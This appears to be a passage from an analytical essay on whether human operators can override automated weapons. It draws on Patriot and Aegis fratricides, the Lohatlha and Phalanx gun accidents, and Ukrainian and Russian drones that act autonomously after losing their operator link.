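The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found shortcomings common to these incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence systems did not share data as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting.

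Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. In the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, hypothetically, that Patriot recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would then have prompted crews to fire at 9 missiles and 41 friendly aircraft. These prompts would have been wrong 82% of the time, even though the system classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly.

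In a massed missile attack, the same classifier would nearly always be right. The Army's instruction to trust the system therefore assumed a war of that kind. Crews in Kuwait had reason to doubt the system, because they had watched false missiles appear on their screens for weeks. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the invasion, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

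Watching was also difficult because real targets were rare. About 60 fire units watching for 30 days makes 1,800 unit-days, or roughly 200 for each of the nine missiles. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to establish vigilance in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley worked on the laboratory's response, a human-factors assessment of the shoot-downs.

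Hawley also had other evidence. He took part in Patriot's development studies from the late 1970s until the system entered service in 1984, and he followed later tests. In 1992 he wrote a review that applied existing research on automation to air defence. None of this was a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how often crews miss errors, but it can show which kinds of error to expect. An Army investigator who read the 1992 review told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

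Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the first minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Early studies suggested that this mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules could not handle ambiguous situations, and Patriot crews were initially instructed not to use it. The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when automatic mode allowed Patriot to engage ballistic missiles. It then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training.

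Hawley attributes what followed to more than automation bias. An operator who supervises a machine has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Long periods without trouble make checking seem unnecessary, and the operator loses both practice and a feel for what is happening. When something goes wrong, the operator notices late and takes longer to regain control. Automation lengthened the parts of the intervention time spent noticing and deciding. The mode gave operators few points at which to influence the computer's reasoning, so in practice they could only let the whole process run or stop it.

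Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley's findings suggest that this could fail if it only gives them more responsibility, because people are bad at supervising automated systems. The Army began to teach crews to question the computer's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened the training substantially, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

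Laboratory experiments have measured how people respond to automated advice, though not among trained crews. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave several hundred people a simulated task of identifying enemies from briefly shown images. The AI's advice was random, yet most participants changed their answers when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. No lives depended on their answers, so the size of the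 effect may be different in a real battery. But the participants made their own judgments before receiving the advice, and many operators don't have time to do that.

### The Vincennes

The computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes was mostly right, but the crew misread it. *Meaning-less Human Control* discusses this case and the Patriot shoot-downs in its study of the human operator's role in targeting decisions.

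On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which connects radar, displays and weapons, can engage targets automatically, but the captain gave permission to fire in this case.

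The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, whereas crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and picking up speed. The mistaken identification probably began when an operator left his IFF query pointed at the airfield, so that a reply from a military aircraft on the ground seemed to come from the airliner.

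The captain had less than four minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. After someone called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted later information to fit an attack. The equipment could have helped them more. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on people reading out numbers from smaller screens, and they reported the wrong trend.

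As Scharre argues, human approval before each engagement can cut short a series of errors. But on the Vincennes, the person who was supposed to catch errors made the single error that killed 290 people.

The Vincennes case does not show that a computer should have made the decision, because the outcome would have depended on the program's rules. A program that fired only at descending fighters would not have fired on the airliner, since the recorded data showed neither a descent nor a fighter. A program with rules as broad as Patriot's in 2003 might have fired anyway. Human approval adds protection when the person can see something the system did not detect, or can recognise that the system is right when everyone else in the room believes otherwise.

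### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in some technologies because their structure makes occasional failures inevitable. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, applies his theory to weapons. The theory attributes these accidents to complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot see directly, so they may not know which part has failed. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one immediately affects the next. The paper questions whether teaming humans with machines is enough to prevent such accidents, since automation can increase operators' workload and leave them struggling to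 understand what the machine is doing.

The F/A-18 case fits this theory well. After the first accident, commanders loosened the coupling by putting the launchers on standby. This precaution contributed to the second accident because it interacted with the automatic mode in a way the tactical director did not foresee, and a single order restored the tight coupling.

The rival theory concerns high-reliability organisations, which manage dangerous work with very few accidents. Hawley's examples, taken from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their staff expect trouble, pay attention to small irregularities and correct errors before they grow. Hawley says that Army Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He also describes the shoot-downs as normal accidents, so he evidently does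 not think one theory excludes the other.

Either theory is hard to test against accidents alone. People who believe in normal accidents can count each disaster as confirmation and each year without one as luck. Those who believe in reliable organisations can blame any disaster on a lack of discipline. A better test is to compare crews who faced the same false information and acted differently.

Riggs's sources describe two such cases. Shortly after White's death, officers at another battery about 100 miles further south saw the F/A-18 that had been flying with him change to a ballistic missile on their screen. They had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers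 no longer trusted the system and held back.

These cases are evidence against the idea that the technology alone determined the outcome, but they only partly support the other theory. The southern battery had more time because it was further from the predicted impact, and the second crew had become cautious because of a fatal mistake. If the fifteen missiles had been real, the same caution would have been a disaster. The accounts also come from unnamed sources, and there were no working recorders to check them against.

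Scharre uses normal accident theory to argue that training, testing and better design can lower the risk of autonomous weapons but never remove it. He argues that even unlikely failures are inevitable over a long enough time, so a military also has to consider how much damage each could do. His later book *Army of None* (2018) also uses the reliability theory, and contrasts the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis. An Aegis captain can decide in advance which kinds of target the ship may engage automatically and which need approval, and crews practise with these settings and with a switch that stops the missiles from firing. Patriot's automatic mode gave its operators far fewer choices. Scharre thinks the safety of Aegis depends heavily on skilled people who understand the automation and can step in, and that an unsupervised weapon would lose that protection.

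The Navy's record since then makes Aegis look less exceptional. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship's IFF had been failing repeatedly, but the people on duty did not know it was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

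Carrier flight decks are a standard example of high reliability, but here a cruiser protecting a carrier shot down one of the carrier's returning aircraft. The discipline on the flight deck did not extend to the cruiser, the Gettysburg, which had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The IFF problem was a software fault that affected ships across the fleet, and by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis. Both theories are therefore relevant, because the shared software had a hidden fault and the crew had little practice in working with the aircraft it had to recognise.

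### What an override needs

An operator can correct a machine only with information that does not depend on the same error. In the earlier hypothetical of 41 false alarms and 9 real missiles, an independent check that caught nine in ten false alarms and passed every real missile would leave about 4 false alarms. A missile symbol that passed the check would represent a real missile about two times in three, up from less than one time in five. If the check were another Patriot battery that made the same mistake, all 41 false alarms would remain and everyone would be more confident in them.

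Before the invasion, soldiers in a Patriot command post in Kuwait were watching what looked like an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. They told Riggs, who saw this happen, that they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. Riggs does not say how the man knew, but the warning came from outside the display that had misled them.

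Operators also need time to use such information, and in air defence much of that time has to come from preparation. The Tornado's IFF probably did not answer any query during the mission, since the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either could have revealed the fault long before the Patriot crew had their one minute to act, and the pilots could then have used the existing procedure for returning without IFF. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, so that a battery would expect friendly aircraft along a particular route.

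Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. In Kuwait, Riggs reports, Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks on the system, so crews first had to tell them apart from missiles when real ones might be coming. Hawley recommends training on hard and unfamiliar cases and long experience in the same job, because crews who learn only fixed drills become as inflexible as the software they supervise. He also wants the Army to let operators try prototypes while designers can still change them.

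Finally, someone must be both authorized and willing to stop the weapon. On the Gettysburg, several people had information that the captain lacked. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so an order that took almost five minutes could not have saved the second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that nobody challenged the decision strongly enough.

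Moving the authority to fire further from the crew also carries risk. After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing on their own judgment, even in self-defence. That made another mistaken launch much less likely. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more that Patriot had to stop.

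## Automatic guns that fired on their own side

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but a rapid-fire gun can do all its damage in a second, before anyone has looked at a screen.

### Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, during a live-firing exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa's Northern Cape, an anti-aircraft gun swung towards the guns beside it and killed nine soldiers. The gun was a computerised, twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon. Its crew had aimed it by hand at a fixed point on the ground, so the accident was not an AI failure or an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target, although some early reports blamed the gun's computer. The accident is still good evidence of how little time people have to override a powered gun.

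The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the sequence to parliament four days later, in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, with four soldiers on each. It was the soldiers' first day with live ammunition, and their targets were 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim each gun and then clamp its barrels in place. In the other mode, called electric, the barrels move freely within boundaries set in a computer.

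The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing. Technicians repaired it while the other guns continued, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells along the row "in under a second". Fifteen soldiers survived with injuries.

Other reports give different figures for the burst. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), which covers the same speech, gives the same number of shells but a time of one-eighth of a second. That figure is probably a mistake, because it implies at least 7,200 rounds a minute from a single barrel, while the fastest Phalanx, a ship-defence gun with six barrels, fires 4,500. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds.

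In the damage formula, the number of shells in the burst sets the upper limit here, and the intervention time cannot be shorter than a human reaction. A person waiting for a signal with a finger on a button needs about a quarter of a second to press it. For a surprised person, 1.5 seconds would be fast.

| Account | Burst | Shells per second | Fired after 0.25 seconds | Fired after 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
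| Mail & Guardian | 15–20 in 0.125 seconds | 120–160 | all | all |
| Lekota | 15–20 in under 1 second | more than 15–20 | at least 4–5 | all |
| Engelbrecht | 8 in 2 seconds | 4 | 1 | 6 |

A surprised operator would have prevented two shells from being fired in the slowest version and none in the others. The quarter-second column is unrealistic because nobody on a firing range is poised to react to a gun firing on its own side. Both columns also leave out the time the gun needs to stop.

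The first press reports differed from Lekota's account. *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (Mail & Guardian, 2007), which repeats a Saturday newspaper's account, says the gun emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it. At the firing rate Lekota gave, two barrels would take about 15 seconds to fire 500 rounds, long enough for somebody to act. But Lekota said each magazine held 137 rounds and only one barrel fired. If he was right about the burst, it ended before anyone could have tried to stop it.

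### A broken pin or a bad design

A military board of inquiry under Johan Jooste, a retired major general, concluded that the cause was mechanical. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and a selector lever, which, judging by its name, switched between hand and motor drive. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and according to Lekota the manufacturer had never told South Africa. The police reached the same conclusion as the board, and Engelbrecht reports that both ruled out software and negligence.

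Most of the evidence for a software or design fault came from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on two upgrade programmes for South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s. Days after the accident, he told the technology news site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Staff had strung a rope between two steel poles to restrain it, and the gun eventually knocked the poles down. He had also heard of a warning from Oerlikon that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time and automated the guns without Oerlikon's help. Young suspected faulty software and a lack of interlocks, devices that prevent an action unless a condition is met.

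The board has better evidence than Young about what made the gun swing. Its technical committee examined the failure and found the same damage in about a fifth of the army's guns, whereas Young was recalling trials from a decade earlier. The crews had set the guns to manual, so the computerised boundaries were not in use, but this does not rule out a fault in other software on the gun.

Young's other complaint and the board's finding could both be right. After the board reported, he said that the gun appeared to have been missing end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a permitted arc. He said they would have halted the swing and cut the mounting's electrical and hydraulic power. A broken pin could explain why the gun began to swing, and a missing stop could explain why it swung as far as its neighbours.

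Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, similarly asked in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* why, if one safety pin broke, the separate static pins that limit the firing area did not help. The board had finished its report by January 2008, but the government did not publish it. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, told parliament that the matter was so sensitive that the chief of the defence force would brief her in person if she asked. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the static pins were missing or broke.

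### Three accidents with Phalanx

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that defends ships against missiles, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when its crew sets it to automatic mode. Early versions fired 50 rounds a second.

In October 1989, two US Navy ships were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or fragments from the Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley and injuring another sailor. The Navy gave no cause in its first account, so that account doesn't support blaming the gun or its crew.

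The accident of 25 February 1991 was much more clearly caused by the machine. The battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that misleads radar-guided missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a thin metal wall and an empty guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

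Accounts differ on what the ships were defending against. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, says it happened that afternoon, hours after the attack. In his version, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and wrongly warned of a missile. The Missouri launched chaff in response, and the cloud fell between the two American ships.

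In its account, the Pentagon wrote that the gun "malfunctioned", but identified no broken part or coding error. Chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so a gun that fires at it may be doing what its makers specified. In that case, the fault lies in validation. Chaff and flares had confused the Silkworm missile's guidance in the morning attack, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, and the same defence later misled a friendly gun.

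In the third accident, on 4 June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri hit an American A-6E aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing over the Pacific. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). Early reports had blamed a mechanical failure.

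The officer's margin for error depended on the length of the tow cable, which is also disputed. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have trailed it by about 23 seconds at the first distance and about 0.6 seconds at the second. The officer could easily have waited for confirmation if the gap was 23 seconds. But the gun fires about 30 rounds in 0.6 seconds, so if the shorter distance is right, no order could have been timed precisely enough and the arrangement itself was dangerous.

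Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras aligned with the barrels, so a crew can see what the gun is pointing at. This helps the crew before it orders the gun to fire, but in automatic mode it helps only if someone looks at the picture in time.

### Barriers that do not depend on the target

Some safeguards on a gun work without information about the target. Sector limits prevent the gun from firing in certain directions, such as towards the ship's own structure. The limit can be a steel stop, a switch that breaks the firing circuit at a certain angle, or a boundary in software. A hold-fire control breaks the circuit at any angle, but a person has to operate it. Mechanical locks, such as the clamp at Lohatlha, keep the barrels from moving.

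Cutting the power stops the motors that turn a gun. It also stops a rotary gun like Phalanx from firing, because its barrels need outside power to spin. Other guns use the energy of each shot to load the next, so they can keep firing without power until the trigger releases.

Some anti-aircraft shells contain a fuse that destroys them after a set time in flight, so that shells that miss do not fall on people far away. Such a fuse could not have protected crews 20 metres from the gun at Lohatlha. It might have protected the Missouri, which was two to three miles from a gun meant for targets about a mile away, but Phalanx guns on ships fire solid metal rounds without a fuse.

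A steel stop limits where a gun can fire, whether its radar has found a missile, a cloud of chaff or a towing aircraft. If the Jarrett's gun had been unable to fire in the Missouri's direction, firing at the chaff would have been harmless. However, a stop also leaves a gap in the defence, because an enemy missile may come from the blocked direction. The gap can be small, because a battleship 270 metres long, seen side-on from two to three miles, covers an arc of only 3 to 5 degrees. But ships move, so the blocked sector protects a friendly ship only while someone keeps it up to date. A gun on a firing range doesn't have this problem, because the crews beside it stay where they are.

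A barrier can fail together with the gun if they share a part. When the computer that aims a gun also enforces its boundaries, one fault can both send the barrels the wrong way and disable the boundaries. A mechanical version of this may have occurred at Lohatlha. The computerised boundaries were off, so only the clamp was left to hold the gun still. If the clamp held the gun through the connection that broke, a single failure both set the gun moving and disabled the clamp. The published findings do not cover how the clamp and the broken connection were related.

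Sheared pins were also a hidden fault across the fleet. In a random selection of eight of the army's 48 guns, the chance of at least one having a sheared pin would be about 87%. Two days before the accident, another battery had done the same exercise with eight guns, which fired 500 to 800 rounds each without trouble. A gun can shoot well with a damaged part or a missing stop, because neither matters until something else goes wrong. Safeguards therefore need their own tests, such as driving an unloaded gun against its stops before each exercise. The board recommended inspection and maintenance before further training, a redesign for safer handling, and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

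A limit can also apply to the number of rounds. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, the latest Phalanx fires at surface targets in bursts of at most 50 rounds, with a gap between them. At 4,500 rounds a minute, each burst lasts two-thirds of a second, which is too short for an operator to interrupt. But if the gap is longer than the intervention time, the operator can prevent the next burst. A wrongful attack would then end after 50 rounds, whereas a gun firing continuously would fire about 260 before an operator who needed 3.5 seconds could stop it.

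### The argument from speed

Pausing is much more dangerous when the target is a missile. Phalanx is the last line of defence, with a range of about one mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS*. The Silkworm fired at the Missouri flew at 605 knots, according to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*. At that speed it would cover the last mile in five or six seconds. An operator who needed 3.5 seconds to approve the shot would leave the gun about two seconds to hit the missile. If two missiles arrived together, one might hit the ship before the operator had approved both shots.

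Keeping an automatic gun in standby can cost lives. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark report* says the crew put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby at about 21.08, when the pilot was already firing his second missile. A lookout reported an incoming missile at about 21.09, but the warning did not reach the officer directing the ship's response. Nobody can know whether the gun would have hit either missile in automatic mode, but it had no chance in standby, and the crew communicated too slowly to make up for that.

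Defenders of automatic guns therefore propose that people set limits in advance and supervise the gun within them. An incident in 1988 shows how this can work. A Silkworm missile was flying towards a convoy escorted by the American warship Chandler, and the ship's captain, Smith, was within a minute or so of firing a long-range missile at it. He held back, but he had set his Phalanx gun to fire automatically if the Silkworm came close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. Smith himself decided whether to fire the long-range missile, and left only the last few seconds to the gun.

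This is the best argument for exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and it is convincing for a ship under missile attack. Human approval does not guarantee safety either, since the Yugiri accident happened because a person ordered the gun to fire. But supervision gives the crew only limited control. A Phalanx firing 50 rounds a second will fire 175 before an operator who needs 3.5 seconds can stop it. The crew's useful decisions are when to switch automatic mode on and off and which directions to block. According to Parken, the Jarrett's gun was still in automatic mode hours after the only real missile attack of the day, with a friendly battleship nearby.

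The argument also does not apply to exercises, and the Lohatlha, El Paso and Yugiri incidents all happened during exercises. No missile was on its way, so the officers in charge could have held every shot until they knew where their own people were. At Lohatlha they could have moved the other crews out of reach before the repaired gun fired again.

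## Attack drones that lose contact with their operators in Ukraine

An attack drone usually flies for minutes before it strikes, so its operator has far more time to correct a mistake than the crew of an automatic gun. But the operator can do so only while the drone's radio link works. In Ukraine both armies jam each other's signals, so designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact.

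By the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed, according to officials cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Most drones still depend on a person to choose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently the two armies used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target.

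With the Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone built from foam and plywood, the operator normally locks the drone onto a target, and an onboard computer then follows the target in the camera image (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). If the link to the operator fails, the drone finishes the attack by itself. The computer tracks a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying what kind of object it is.

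Under the Pentagon's definitions, the Molniya is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile. But nobody can stop it after the link to its operator fails, and its computer could not recognise a red cross on the roof of the truck it was following.

### Five responses to a lost link

An attack drone that loses contact with its operator has five basic responses. It can finish the attack, wait for the link to return, fly home, disarm itself or self-destruct.

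| Response | Military cost | Risk to civilians | Is there a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Low, since jamming no longer protects the target | High if the operator chose wrongly or people have since arrived | No |
| Wait in the air | The target may escape, and the enemy has longer to shoot the drone down | Low at first, but the drone must eventually do something else | Only while its battery or fuel lasts |
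| Return | The attack fails, and an armed drone flies towards its own side | Low at the target, but a crash on the way back can kill | Yes, if it can find its way and land without exploding |
| Disarm and come down | The army loses the drone, and the enemy may recover it | The fall can injure people, and explosive remains on the ground | Partly, if the disarming works |
| Self-destruct | The army loses the drone but leaves the enemy less to study | Depends on who is below | Only over empty ground |

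If a drone that loses contact does anything other than continue its attack, the enemy gains some control over it. A fail-safe that makes drones give up whenever they lose contact helps the enemy, because a jammer then protects everything within its range. Bondar describes the Molniya's homing system as a practical answer to this problem.

Under Scharre's scheme for uncrewed vehicles, a Molniya drone that continues towards an approved target after losing contact would count as "fail-safe", because it attacks only what a person has authorised. But if a bus has stopped beside the target since the operator last saw it, the drone has no harmless state to switch to.

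According to Bondar, Ukrainian experts have described a reconnaissance version of the V2U, another Russian drone, that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute after its mission. That version has a safe state, but the attack version carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, so even a gentle landing can leave a bomb in a field or a street.

Disarming also has a military disadvantage, because the enemy can recover and study an intact drone. When Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, some of its drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian investigators read the stored terrain images and the targeting code from the drones' unencrypted computers. An army that wants to keep such information secret has a reason to prefer self-destruction, even where disarming would be safer for people on the ground.

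### Timers, area limits and abort functions

Designers can also limit where and for how long a drone may attack. The US directive requires autonomous weapons to operate within such limits, and some treaty proposals would too.

A timer ends the attack after a set period. It needs no outside signal, so jamming does not affect it, and it limits how far a lost drone can go. A drone that flies at 30 kilometres an hour can travel at most 5 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. Doubling the time to 20 minutes quadruples the area to about 314 square kilometres.

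An area limit can be much tighter, but the drone has to be able to determine its position. Satellite navigation is easy to jam. The V2U carries only one satellite receiver and appears to navigate by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain, according to CUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI guided Russian drone built with foreign components*. Snow or a destroyed row of houses could make those images misleading. A drone with no position fix would drift 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes if it did not correct for a wind of 3 metres a second.

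A timer still works when the drone has miscalculated its position, so combining it with a geographic boundary protects better than using either alone. Neither limit makes the drone harmless, because it has to land, crash or explode somewhere when the time runs out or it reaches the boundary.

The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, has an abort function that its manufacturer calls "wave-off". It lets the operator break off an attack late in the approach and choose another target. This override works only if the link to the operator holds and the picture is clear enough for the operator to see a mistake.

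A drone could abort an attack without an operator, for example if its target left the permitted area, but only for reasons it could detect by itself. If its software can't tell a tank from an ambulance, it could not identify an ambulance as a reason to abort.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test in which operators deliberately gave up contact with their drones. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode and searched a set area for anything their software recognised as a target. The operators received no video and could not intervene.

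Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. Piloted drones then inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

Nearly all of this comes from Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal, and Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that nobody has published footage or other direct evidence. Kokhanovskyy now runs Aero Center, a company that had no part in the test, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*.

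Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024. This is only a possible confirmation, because the claim appears in a sentence about former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov and the wording leaves it unclear whether he made it himself.

Even if the account is accurate, the inspection could establish very little about how well the drones worked. Inspectors could find dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but they could not tell which drone had attacked them or how the software had classified them. If one drone hit each target, the inspection accounts for about three of the ten drones. Several drones may have hit the same target, and others may have crashed or attacked something the inspectors did not find.

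Kokhanovskyy was much more confident. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the search area. To know that, he would have needed a list beforehand of everyone and everything in the area. Without one, nobody can tell how many legitimate targets the drones missed, or whether they attacked anyone they should have spared.

The choice of area was therefore the main protection for civilians. It works only if everyone in the area is an enemy soldier, so it doesn't protect someone still living in a cellar there. A soldier who wants to surrender is also unprotected, because nobody is watching who could call off the attack.

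Kokhanovskyy said the test remained a single experiment because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The ban evidently still allows software to steer a drone at the end. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose Ukrainian drone unit had no part in the test, said his unit's drones can track a target and fly the last few metres themselves, but never choose a target without an operator. Kokhanovskyy said officials and defence companies are discussing whether to loosen the ban.

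### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August The New York Times reported that its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was to choose the exact target. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

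The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Air defence officials said this one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. But this doesn't show that software was choosing the target, because a drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. That claim rests mainly on code from a recovered computer. The investigators said the code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

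The public cannot check what that code contains. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers photographed in them were its Jetson Orin model, which sells for a few hundred dollars. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article.

Reports about the hardware also differ. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that Ukraine had recovered a Molniya with no antenna, but no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed that it contained a Jetson Orin. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies the board in such a drone as a FlyCore FC-202. Russia may be using more than one version of the drone.

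Sources disagree about how autonomous some drones are, so claims of autonomy call for caution. Bondar reports that the V2U lacks the parts an operator would need to control it, but CUAS Hub says an operator can also fly it by live video. They may be describing different versions. In an earlier case, the Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone had hit a fast-moving Ukrainian sea drone, and reports credited the Lancet's improved software. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar's institute that a person had probably steered the final approach.

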